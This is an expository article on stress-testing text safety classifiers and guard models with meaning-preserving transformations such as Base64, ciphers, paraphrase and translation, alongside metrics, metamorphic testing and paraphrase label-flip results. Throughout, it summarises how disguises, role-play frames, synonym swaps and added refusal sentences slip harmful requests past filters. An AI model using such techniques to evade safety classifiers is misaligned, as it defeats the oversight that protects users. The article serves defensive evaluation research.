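# Meaning-preserving transformations as a stress test for text safety classifiers

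## Text safety classifiers and how their errors are counted

A text safety classifier is a model that reads text and outputs a verdict, or a score, for harm. Companies that run chatbots place classifiers around the target model, the model that answers the user, to stop dangerous requests that the target model might otherwise fulfil. A classifier should judge a message by its meaning, but the same meaning can take many forms. "How do I bake bread without yeast?" means the same thing in Welsh, in a clumsy paraphrase, or in Base64, a scheme that rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Because these meaning-preserving transformations leave the content unchanged, the correct safety label stays the same too. A simple stress test is therefore to apply one, run the classifier again, and check whether its verdict changes. How much a changed verdict matters depends on where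 the classifier is placed and which of its errors are being counted.

### Where a classifier can sit

A safety classifier can be placed before the target model, after it, or both. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with both, in which an input filter checks the prompt, the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer. An attack on the whole system succeeds only if it passes both filters and still produces harmful output.

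*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at the AI company Anthropic. The system's output classifier rescores the answer at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score passes a set level. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor that uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt.

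The classifier is often a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Two examples are Llama Guard, from Meta, and Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen Team (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, supports 119 languages and dialects, and has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy applied.

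Classifiers also differ in what they are built to detect. Jailbreak filters flag attempts to get the target model past its safety training, while harmful-content classifiers flag dangerous or abusive material, however politely someone asks for it. Many guard models do both. Qwen3Guard's policy has eight categories of harmful content and a ninth for jailbreaks, which applies only to prompts because responses are judged by the harm they contain.

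Reasoning monitors read the chain of thought that many current models write before they answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) defines this kind of monitoring as one language model inspecting another's reasoning and flagging what it finds. Some monitors look for harmful content, much as a guard model would. Others look for misbehaviour, and their ultimate goal, according to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), is to detect whether a model is taking dangerous actions, which is a separate question from whether the text is harmful to read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that even legible reasoning helps only if a monitor can use it to catch the misbehaviour.

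Guard models have difficulty classifying reasoning traces even when they only have to judge the content. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning traces and final answers. Fourteen did best on prompts, somewhat worse on answers and worst on reasoning. This gap matters because the model being checked can spell out harmful material in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer.

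The last option is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the target model's internal activations instead of the text. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a message, so a probe needs almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues put a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model using about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. In their final system, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Probes may also help against rewording, because internal signals may keep a trace of malicious intent after the surface of the prompt has changed. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, give this hope as a motive for this whole family of detectors.

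### From score to verdict

Most of these classifiers compute a numerical score. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models in a local language setting, derives one even for guard models that write "safe" or "unsafe", using the probability the model gives to its first output token. To turn a score into a verdict, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the system flags the message.

The operator usually chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, scores a batch of benign prompts, and sets the threshold so that only that share of them scores above it. For a 5% rate, 95% of the benign prompts score below the threshold. Sharma and colleagues instead tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while false alarms stayed under fixed caps. Their earlier prototype, which prioritized robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's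 Claude.ai. The later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

A detector's false-positive rate depends on the benign messages used to set its threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive budget on a curated set of instructions, then ran the same detectors on prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known benign and malicious prompts, wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real prompts, depending on the target model. It exceeded the budget because real users write differently from the people who compile instruction datasets.

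### Recall, false positives, F1 and AUROC

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Forgetting that these rates have different denominators causes much confusion. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, so its denominator can include messages from both groups.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. It is the most common main score reported for guard models, but it can mislead. Xin and colleagues tested six filters on 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. Llama Guard had a recall of 0.96, a false-positive rate of 0.06 and an F1 of 0.95. Prompt Guard, another Meta model, flagged every prompt, so its recall and false-positive rate were both 1.00. Its F1 was still 0.67, higher than the 0.60 of InjecGuard, which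 caught 46% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged only 6% of the harmless ones.

F1 also depends on how the test set defines harm. Qwen3Guard can run in a strict mode, which counts "controversial" text as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts it as safe. On the ToxicChat prompt benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another prompt benchmark, strict mode scores higher, with 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode.

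AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Because it does not depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing detectors but rather poor at predicting what a deployed one will catch. In one case that Tehabsim and colleagues report, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on a family of attacks that append an optimised suffix to the prompt, but it caught 11.4% of them at the threshold for a 5% budget.

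The detector missed most attack prompts because their scores were bunched just below the threshold, though still above those of most harmless prompts. When the realised false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, recall rose from 11.4% to 100%. Under a stricter 1% false-positive limit, no detector that read model internals averaged more than 41.6% recall across twelve attack families, although average AUROC reached 0.962. In a stress test, a transformation that slightly lowers every harmful score could likewise push a whole class of messages below the threshold while barely changing AUROC.

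### A million messages

Real traffic is mostly harmless, which affects how to interpret the rates. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, and the classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Now suppose the senders of the harmful messages all apply a transformation that cuts recall to 60%.

| | Original wording | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 950 | 600 |
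| Harmful messages missed | 50 | 400 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 999 | 999 |
| All flagged messages | 1,949 | 1,599 |
| Precision | 49% | 38% |

Even in the first column, slightly more than half of the messages the classifier flags are harmless. Its F1 is 0.64 on this traffic, but would be 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages.

In the second column, misses rise eightfold, while false alarms stay the same because the harmless messages are unchanged. An operator who tracks only false alarms would not notice the difference. The total number of flags falls by 18%, but a week with fewer messages could produce the same drop. The 400 missed messages are not labeled as harmful, so the operator cannot tell that the classifier missed them.

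Operators have a practical reason to watch false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (2026) notes that at realistic proportions of harmful text, the false-positive rate, not recall, determines reviewers' workload. In its example of an email filter, a false-positive rate of 1% sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts, and a rate of 1.5% sends 750. A balanced evaluation would hide this difference.

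The 0.1% in the example is close to actual practice, at least for the best systems. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated Anthropic's classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic over a month. Open guard models have much higher false-positive rates. PolyGuard-8B, which Wu and colleagues single out as well balanced on prompts, misses 9.58% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 9.11% of the safe ones. On the million messages above, that would mean about 91,000 false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic's classifiers guard only against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while PolyGuard was tested on nine categories of risk. Still, a guard model's recall at a 9% false-positive rate is a poor guide to what the same model would catch at 0.1%.

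### A refusal is not a detection

Many published jailbreak results report an attack success rate rather than measuring a classifier. This rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack got an answer from the target model that a judge labeled harmful. The judge may be a program that searches for a list of refusal phrases, or another language model; *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes both methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most such studies define safety as refusal.

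Attack success rates depend on how many tries a study allows. Some studies give the attacker one try per request, while others count a success if any of several hundred tries works. One well-known study allowed 392 tries, at which a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The ensemble success rate, the share of harmful requests that get through under at least one transformation in a set, also grows with the number of attempts. Judges add errors of their own. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but their measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each.

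Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, whether the target model declines it or a classifier's false positive blocks it. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which is a routine way to stop a program. A model that explains the command and a model that declines to help with violence have both written harmless responses, so a harm label does not distinguish them. WildGuard, a guard model, therefore labels harm in the prompt, harm in the response and the presence of a refusal separately. The refusal label is needed to calculate measures like the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched benign requests in the same form.

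A target model's refusals and a classifier's verdicts can differ sharply on the same attack. Xin and colleagues measured both, along with a pass rate, the share of harmful samples that a filter flagged neither as a prompt nor as a response. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, an attack called Adaptive succeeded 99% of the time with no filter in place, but Llama Guard flagged all of those prompts. Against Qwen2.5-7B, an attack called DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, never succeeded, but OpenAI's moderation filter let 27% of the samples through. An increase in harmful answers after translation or encoding is therefore evidence about the target model's refusals, and is evidence about a classifier only if one was running during the test.

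## What counts as preserving meaning, and why the verdict should survive it

A stress test needs a rule for which changes to a text count. Let y(x) be the correct safety label of a text x under the policy that the classifier enforces, and let T(x) be the same text after some change. T preserves meaning, in the sense that matters for a safety classifier, when

y(T(x)) = y(x)

for every text in the test. A classifier f passes on a given text when f(T(x)) = f(x). Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, state the same condition for guard models: every paraphrase of a response should receive the label that the original received.

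The definition concerns labels, but labelling every transformed text by hand would defeat the purpose of an automatic test. Testers therefore rely on easier checks, such as whether the text decodes back to the original or whether a second model classifies the two as having the same meaning, although neither check guarantees that the label is unchanged.

### Four standards

A transformation T is recoverable if some procedure turns T(x) back into exactly x. It keeps the sense if T(x) means the same thing as x, and it keeps the label if T(x) and x have the same correct verdict. It is readable if the target model can understand T(x) and act on it. Of these standards, the definition requires only that the transformation keep the label. The table applies all four to the question "How do I bake bread without yeast?"

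| Change to the question | Recoverable | Same sense | Same label | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model |
| A made-up substitution alphabet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often only after training |
| Paraphrase: "What's a way to make bread if I have no yeast?" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistranslation: "How do I bake bread without flour?" | No | No | Yes, by luck | Yes |
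| Change of tone: "Tell me how to bake bread without yeast, you idiot." | No | Same request, new insult | Depends on the policy | Yes |
| Role-play frame: "You are a village baker in 1750. A customer asks: How do I bake bread without yeast?" | Yes, by cutting the frame | No, it adds content | Yes | Yes |

Recoverability, the standard that the original text can be restored, is the easiest to check but a poor guide to whether meaning is preserved. A rule that swaps the words "yeast" and "flour" wherever they occur restores any text when applied twice, but after one application the bread question is about flour instead of yeast. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, study only invertible transformations but add that invertibility alone does not guarantee preserved meaning.

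The mistranslated question keeps its label only because almost every question about bread is harmless. A translation error is more likely to change the label of a dangerous request. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that a request about hot-wiring a car in one safety benchmark had been translated as a request about warming one, which a classifier is right to allow.

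Whether the insult should change the label depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. It should not affect the output of a filter for weapons information, but it may reasonably affect that of a harassment filter.

The role-play frame adds a setting, a speaker and a purpose. These don't matter for a request about bread, but they can matter a great deal for one close to the edge of a policy, because a good answer might now be a scene in a story instead of a set of instructions. A tester who uses such frames has to show separately that the label stays the same, because keeping the original question in the prompt doesn't guarantee it. Fictional frames like DeepInception's may therefore be poor tests of invariance even if they work very well as attacks.

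### What a disguise costs the reader

Readability depends on the model as much as on the text. Li and colleagues mostly used a cipher that replaces each letter with a fixed other letter. On plain text, GPT-4.1 mini scored 79.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 90.7% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and 85.7% on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. On the same questions in cipher, it scored 0.0% on all three. After fine-tuning on enciphered text, it scored 53.0%, 90.0% and 88.0%, so the cipher had preserved the information. Before fine-tuning, the model also gave no harmful answers to enciphered harmful requests. A jailbreak study would count that as perfect safety, although the model presumably could not read the requests.

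The opposite case also occurs. Thureck and Rüdian (2026), in *CyrillicQA*, put 790 English questions about common misconceptions to GPT-5.2 in three scripts. Accuracy was 91.14% in ordinary spelling, 90.51% in the International Phonetic Alphabet and 82.91% when Cyrillic letters spelled out the English sounds. Nobody can turn the Cyrillic version back into the exact original, because the transcription merges some distinctions, but the model read most of it without special training. (With two answer options per question, guessing would score about 50%, and the model may have met the dataset before.)

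A disguise can also make the answer worse even when the request stays legible. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises that scatter a request across a longer text and obscure the reply. When they applied these to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so the first disguise removed about 85% of the model's margin over guessing, and the second about half.

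Stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, lowered models' scores on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Across all the models, the average loss was larger on GPQA Diamond, which requires more reasoning (21.8%), than on a biology test that requires little (12.0%). Zhu and colleagues kept the best of ten prompting strategies for each jailbreak, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier result. They advise developers not to rely on this loss of performance when arguing that a model is safe.

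A missed message does little harm as long as the target model cannot read it, so a tester who wants to measure current danger should check whether the target can read each message, as well as recording the classifier's verdict. The result soon goes out of date, though. If an operator upgrades the target model and keeps the old classifier, the new model may be able to read harmful messages that the classifier still misses.

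### Testing without an answer key

The practice of changing an input and comparing the outputs comes from software engineering. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) uses it to test programs whose answers are hard to verify. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, proving that no shorter path exists may be impractical. But if the links have no direction, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. If the program returns 34 one way and 31 the other, it has a bug, and the tester has found it without knowing the true distance.

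A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the inputs satisfy the relation R_i, the outputs must satisfy the relation R_o. In the stress test, R_i is x₂ = T(x₁), and R_o is that the two verdicts match. Other relations require the outputs to differ, since a change such as replacing a word with its antonym should often change the answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) argues that the benefit is mostly economic, because a relation written once can check millions of inputs without labels.

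Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and used 36 of them to test three language models, running about 560,000 tests. On average, the outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests. In about 11%, the model was inconsistent even though its answer to the original input was correct, so a conventional test on that input would have missed the fault. In about 27%, the outputs satisfied the relation but the original answer was wrong. Consistency is easy to measure because it needs no answer key, but without one, the test cannot detect a model that makes the same mistake on both inputs.

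*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to content moderation, using alterations found in real messages. Three annotators read 2,000 messages from Twitter, a British forum about text-message spam, the shopping site Taobao and a collection of abusive Chinese posts. They judged 1,476 of the messages toxic, and judged that 121 of those had been deliberately altered to get past a filter. The researchers derived eleven kinds of alteration from these 121 messages and made each one a relation. Six change characters ("Weather" to "Waether"), four change words ("Night" to "Nite", "Hello" to "Hola"), and one surrounds the message with harmless sentences. Sound-alike spellings made up 36.4% of the altered messages, and surrounding text made up 2.5%.

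Wang and colleagues tested each moderation system only on toxic messages that it had caught in their original form, so each failure in their results is a message that the system missed only after the message was changed. Among the commercial systems, Google's Perspective had the highest failure rate, at 83.9%. These systems are older than today's guard models, so the design of the test is more relevant now than the failure rates.

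Two annotators also rated whether altered messages were still toxic, using 100 messages for each of the eleven kinds of alteration, and the average rating was 4.51 out of 5. That average can hide a low rating for one kind. Abbreviation, which produced the 83.9%, looks like a possible case, since a reader who sees initials out of context may not know what they stand for. Adding harmless sentences does change the meaning of the message, but the toxic label still applies because the abuse is still there, even when it is surrounded by a basketball report.

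Testers have since moved from moderation software to chatbots. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a multilingual benchmark that uses seven relations to check whether a model's safety behaviour stays consistent.

### Why a changed verdict is an error

The argument for invariance has two premises and an observation:

1. The correct label of a message depends only on what the message says.
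2. T leaves what the message says unchanged, so x and T(x) have the same correct label.
3. The classifier gives x and T(x) different verdicts.

At least one of the verdicts must therefore be wrong, but the tester can't tell which from the disagreement alone. If a classifier passes the bread question in English and flags it in Base64, the error is a false positive, and the encoding hasn't helped anyone get past the filter.

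People usually go further and conclude that the classifier relies on form. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) give a causal justification for this step in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. In their example, a program that judges the sentiment of restaurant reviews should give the same output when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". Let Z be the factor that should not matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been with Z set to z and everything else left alone. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to Z when it gives X(z) and X(z′) the same output for all z and z′. Because X(z) and X(z′) differ only through Z, any difference between their scores must come from Z too.

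The same framework explains why a classifier would learn to rely on form. Suppose most of the harmful examples in a training set are blunt requests in English. Bluntness and English then help predict harm, although neither makes a request harmful, so the classifier learns to use them. These clues fail when the link between form and harm changes, and an attacker can change it at will. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, the invariant predictor that is most accurate on the training data is still the most accurate invariant predictor after such a change.

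They also point out that nobody can fully check invariance from ordinary data, because it never contains the alternative version of each text. Testers can create these versions with encodings and paraphrases, but only for a finite sample of texts. A single changed verdict therefore refutes invariance, but no number of unchanged verdicts can prove it.

### Three objections

People rarely write in cipher by accident, so a disguise may be evidence of bad intent. If it is, the correct label depends on more than what a message says, and the first premise is false. Developers act on this. For example, Cunningham and colleagues describe input classifiers that learn during training to block ciphers.

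How strongly a disguise suggests harm depends on how often harmless messages look disguised, which the pilot study by Wang and colleagues did not count. Suppose that 8.2% of harmful messages are disguised, the share the study found among toxic ones, and that 0.5% of harmless messages look disguised because they contain code, encoded data or odd spelling. In a million messages with 1,000 harmful ones, 82 harmful and 4,995 harmless messages would look disguised. A disguised appearance would then be real evidence of harm, raising its probability from 0.1% to 1.6%, but about 98 of every 100 messages blocked on form alone would be harmless.

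The objection is sound for a jailbreak filter, whose policy covers attempts to get past safety training. Disguising a text can change its correct label, so a disguise does not count as a meaning-preserving transformation for that filter. The objection seems much weaker for a harmful-content classifier, since a bread recipe in Base64 is still a bread recipe.

Some policies concern the wording itself. If a children's website bans swear words whatever the message says, a polite paraphrase of a banned message complies with the rule. Here too the correct label has changed, and the tester should choose another transformation. Veitch and colleagues accept that the analyst decides which dependencies count as spurious for a particular use. The tester therefore needs to know the policy before designing the test.

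The last objection is that a verdict can change by chance. Cho and colleagues, whose models generate text with some randomness, took 99,099 tests that had failed once and ran them nine more times. Only 28% failed all ten times, and 62% failed at least six times. Most of the failures were therefore fairly stable, but a single run overstates how many there are. A guard model that computes a fixed score doesn't have this randomness, but a paraphrase may move its score from 0.49 to 0.51 every time. The verdict then changes reliably, even though such a small change in score means very little.

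Recording how much the score changes helps to distinguish large shifts from small ones that happen to cross the threshold. In one example from Pinneri and Louizos, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" has a safety score of 0.98, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" has a score of 0.41. This difference of 0.57 is too large to attribute to the choice of threshold.

### Checking that the meaning survived

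That pair of refusals also shows how hard the second premise is to judge. Both sentences are harmless, so the label is the same, but they are not quite equivalent, because only the longer one implies that the user's request was unsafe.

Bad transformations inflate the failure count. When Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 violations by hand, only 62% were real faults, and the most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the text by the wrong amount. In one case, a rule that introduces spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, and failing to answer a question garbled that badly is not a fault in the model.

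Testers can verify an exact encoding without judgement by decoding the text and comparing it with the original character by character. There are three common checks for other transformations.

The easiest way to check that a paraphrase preserves meaning is to ask a language model whether the two sentences mean the same. Pinneri and Louizos used a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both to write their paraphrases and to filter them. They tested the filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, counting pairs rated at least 4 out of 5 as equivalent. Its precision was 64.12%, so more than a third of the pairs it accepted were not equivalent. Requiring the model to be at least 98% confident raised precision to 91.67% but cut recall to 6.51%, so the filter rejected nearly all the equivalent pairs. Some doubtful pairs got through, such as "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized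 access". They present this pair as an example of an unstable score, which rose from 0.21 to 0.90. But the second instruction lets authorised people in, so some change in the score may be justified.

Similarity measures convert two texts into numbers and compare the numbers. To check a translation, a tester can translate it back and measure how close the result is to the original. Translating back can hide an error, though. If "The seal is asleep" becomes a German sentence about a wax seal ("Siegel"), the German word translates back as "seal", and the result matches the original perfectly. Similarity measures can also rate two texts as different when they mean the same thing. In the question-answering tests of Cho and colleagues, 31% of the false alarms arose because different ways of saying that the answer is unknown were not scored as equivalent.

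Native speakers catch much of this, including mistranslations in published benchmarks. In Zhang and colleagues' study, they rated 40 of 945 translated prompts poor or unintelligible. But human review is slow and expensive, and that study had only one speaker judge each language. Even a translation that gets full marks can shift the framing. The speakers rechecked 30 such prompts that had made models behave very differently across languages, and in five of them the request came across as less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than in English. Whether such a shift changes the correct label again depends on the policy.

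### Three senses of "universal"

Writers sometimes call a test or an attack of this kind universal, and the word can make three quite different claims.

The test applies to nearly every text classifier, provided the transformation preserves the label under that classifier's policy. The tester only has to send in texts and read the verdicts, without needing labels or access to the classifier's internals.

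The results of Wang and colleagues count against the much stronger claim that one transformation defeats every classifier. Inserting stray symbols into abusive words produced a failure rate of 57.1% for Google's system, 2.2% for Huawei's and 0.0% for Baidu's, and merging adjacent letters into look-alike characters fooled none of the systems. Cunningham and colleagues use the established term "universal jailbreak" for a strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on most of the target questions in some domain. Such a strategy is universal across questions, but the safeguards may belong to a single system, so the term does not imply the stronger claim.

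A classifier can pass the test without being robust. Passing shows only that its verdicts stayed the same for the texts and transformations tested, and those verdicts could all be wrong. Prompt Guard flagged everything in the comparison by Xin and colleagues. If it had also flagged every transformed text, it would have passed, because no verdict would have changed.

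## Paraphrase and round-trip translation

Rewording a question takes no special tools, and the target model usually processes the new version as easily as the old one. A paraphrase that the classifier misses is therefore more worrying than a missed cipher that the target cannot decode.

### Cues in the training data

A classifier can come to rely on any feature that tends to accompany a label in its training data. For example, a very simple filter might add up evidence word by word. If "exploit" occurs in 20% of the harmful prompts in its training set and 1% of the harmless ones, the word adds ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0, to the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the harm score. Its absence subtracts about 0.2. If the filter gives "How do museums exploit natural light?" a harm score of 0.60, changing "exploit" to "use" lowers the score to about 0.06. This question is harmless, but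 the same swap would remove just as much evidence from a harmful one.

Guard models process words in context, so no single word has a fixed weight, but training can still favour shortcuts. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes this problem in models trained to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Trigger words are common in the attack samples and rare in the benign ones, so they predict attacks very well in training. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), which concerns safety training for reasoning models, adds that models first learn simple cues such as sensitive words and formatting. Once those cues have reduced the training error, the remaining error gives the model little training signal for learning what harmful intent looks like.

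*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) counts how often one such cue, refusal, appears in WildGuardMix, the training set for WildGuard. Of the set's 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, and all of these are labeled "unharmful". Developers often get their harmless responses from a safety-trained model, which mostly refuses, and their harmful ones from a model without that training.

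The researchers then added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses and changed nothing else. At least one of three such sentences flipped WildGuard's verdict to harmless on 37.7% of the harmful responses, while three control sentences together flipped 0.7%. For two guards trained on more varied harmless responses, the refusal sentences flipped about 5% of verdicts, close to the control rates. Adding a sentence isolates a single cue, whereas a paraphrase may add and remove several at once.

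Grammar and style can also affect a classifier's decisions. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite prompts for image generators in five English dialects. A text filter called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of the benign prompts in standard American English and 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English. Random typing errors, tuned to shift the text's numerical representation by the same amount, changed the false-positive rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. This suggests that the filter was responding to features of the dialect rather than to unfamiliar text in general. In Jamaican English, however, the false-positive rate fell by 7.5 points.

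Removing the cues a classifier relies on can also make the message less effective. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), up to 20 rounds of synonym substitution got 232 of 1,440 jailbreak prompts past a filter that compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks. A second filter stopped most of those, and 20 of the 1,440 prompts (1.4%) ended in a successful jailbreak, compared with 4.9% before the rewording. The substitutions may have weakened whatever made the prompts work on the target model.

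### What the label flip rate counts

Pinneri and Louizos measure paraphrase sensitivity with the label flip rate, the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase receives the opposite label. For N originals, where a_j is an original and a_j1, a_j2, … are its paraphrases:

LFR = (1/N) × (number of originals j with label(a_ji) ≠ label(a_j) for some i)

A text counts as flipped if the classifier changes its label on any of the paraphrases, so the label flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases per text. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping, the rate would be 5% with one paraphrase per text and about 40% with ten. Real flips aren't independent, because paraphrases of a borderline text tend to flip together, but rates measured with different numbers of paraphrases per text are still hard to compare.

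The label flip rate is computed without correct labels, so it also doesn't show which of the two labels was right. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a study of guard models that read prompts with retrieved documents attached, therefore separates flips that correct an error from flips that introduce one. Pinneri and Louizos could not do this because they had no human labels.

### Six guard models

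Pinneri and Louizos took prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for detecting hate speech, and had the small model Qwen 1.5 4B answer them, reword the answers and filter the rewordings. Six guard models scored the answers for safety from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. (The researchers later used such paraphrase sets to train the guards to be consistent.)

The first three columns of results group the original answers by the guard's safety score into confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 and above). The last two columns split the same answers at the threshold. All figures are label flip rates in percent, measured before any extra training.

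| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe | Below 0.5 | 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.00 | 76.92 | 0.80 | 79.49 | 1.29 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.00 | 83.33 | 0.25 | 59.09 | 0.54 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.71 | 48.58 | 0.77 | 67.44 | 4.28 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.00 | 23.55 | 0.06 | 79.66 | 1.48 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.12 | 51.35 | 0.49 | 63.64 | 0.84 |
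| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.90 | 50.00 | 0.58 | 59.38 | 1.09 |

The classifiers flipped 36% to 75% of their confidently unsafe ratings, but under 1% of their confidently safe ones. Larger models were not consistently more stable. The 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian flipped 60% of its confidently unsafe ratings, compared with 36% for the 2-billion-parameter version.

Regression to the mean could explain why rewording flips more verdicts from unsafe to safe than the reverse. When a guard rates thousands of mostly harmless answers, a few will get a low safety score because of their wording, and almost any rewording will raise it. The table would therefore be lopsided even if many of the flips were corrections, so it does not establish that rewording hides harm from these guards. The flips still count against the guards, because one of the two verdicts must be wrong if the meaning was preserved.

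The rates for confidently unsafe answers may also rest on very few cases. Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many answers each column covers, but the percentages imply minimum counts. The larger Granite Guardian's confidently safe group must have at least 1,539 answers to produce a rate of 0.06%. The confidently unsafe rates of 35.71% and 53.12% could come from as few as 14 and 32 answers (5 of 14 and 17 of 32). Multiples of those counts would fit equally well, so it is a guess that the groups are this small. If they are, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 16% to 61% and from 36% to 69%, too wide to tell which guard is steadier.

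Small groups also distort the averages. Pinneri and Louizos give Llama Guard 3 8B an average label flip rate of 44.53%, which weights the three confidence groups equally. If 22 of 2,000 answers scored below 0.5 (59.09% is 13 of 22) and the rest scored above, the last two columns would imply about 24 flips in all, or 1.2% of the answers.

Rewriting in a distinctive style affected the safe answers much more. When answers were rewritten as Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk, the guards reversed their verdicts on between 6% and 49% of the answers they had confidently rated safe.

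### One small model as writer and judge

Qwen both writes and filters the paraphrases, which is the weakest part of the design. Its filter had a measured precision of 64%, but the precision is probably higher in this use. Only about a quarter of the sentence pairs in that measurement were equivalent, whereas a model asked for paraphrases should produce mostly good ones. If 80% of Qwen's paraphrases were sound, the same error rates would give a precision of about 96%.

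A 4% error rate among paraphrases would be fine for a measure that averages over them, but a single bad paraphrase can add a flip to the label flip rate. With ten paraphrases per answer, about a third of the sets would contain at least one bad paraphrase. Qwen's mistakes may also be correlated, since a model that misses a shift in meaning while rewording could easily miss it again while judging.

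The published examples show some drift in meaning. In one, a statement that certain people are required to return to their national jurisdictions became a demand that they go back to their own country, and Llama Guard's safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The first version sounds like a legal notice and the second is a familiar taunt, so the lower score may well be right.

The two refusals that scored 0.98 and 0.41 are not quite equivalent either, but both are harmless, so the 0.41 is still an error. Such an error looks rare. Pinneri and Louizos used Llama Guard 3 8B to score 19 hand-written refusals after a range of prompts, and each refusal averaged 0.959 or higher. One of them, a refusal of "harmful discussions" worded almost the same as the sentence that scored 0.41, averaged 0.999.

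Large score changes were rare, but for 12 of the 19 refusals, at least one prompt produced a score more than 0.9 away from the reference refusal's score. A guard model reads the prompt along with the response, so a toxic prompt can apparently lower the score of a harmless reply. The pair therefore illustrates an unstable score well, but is a poor guide to how often rewording alone causes one.

### Separating wording from noise and content

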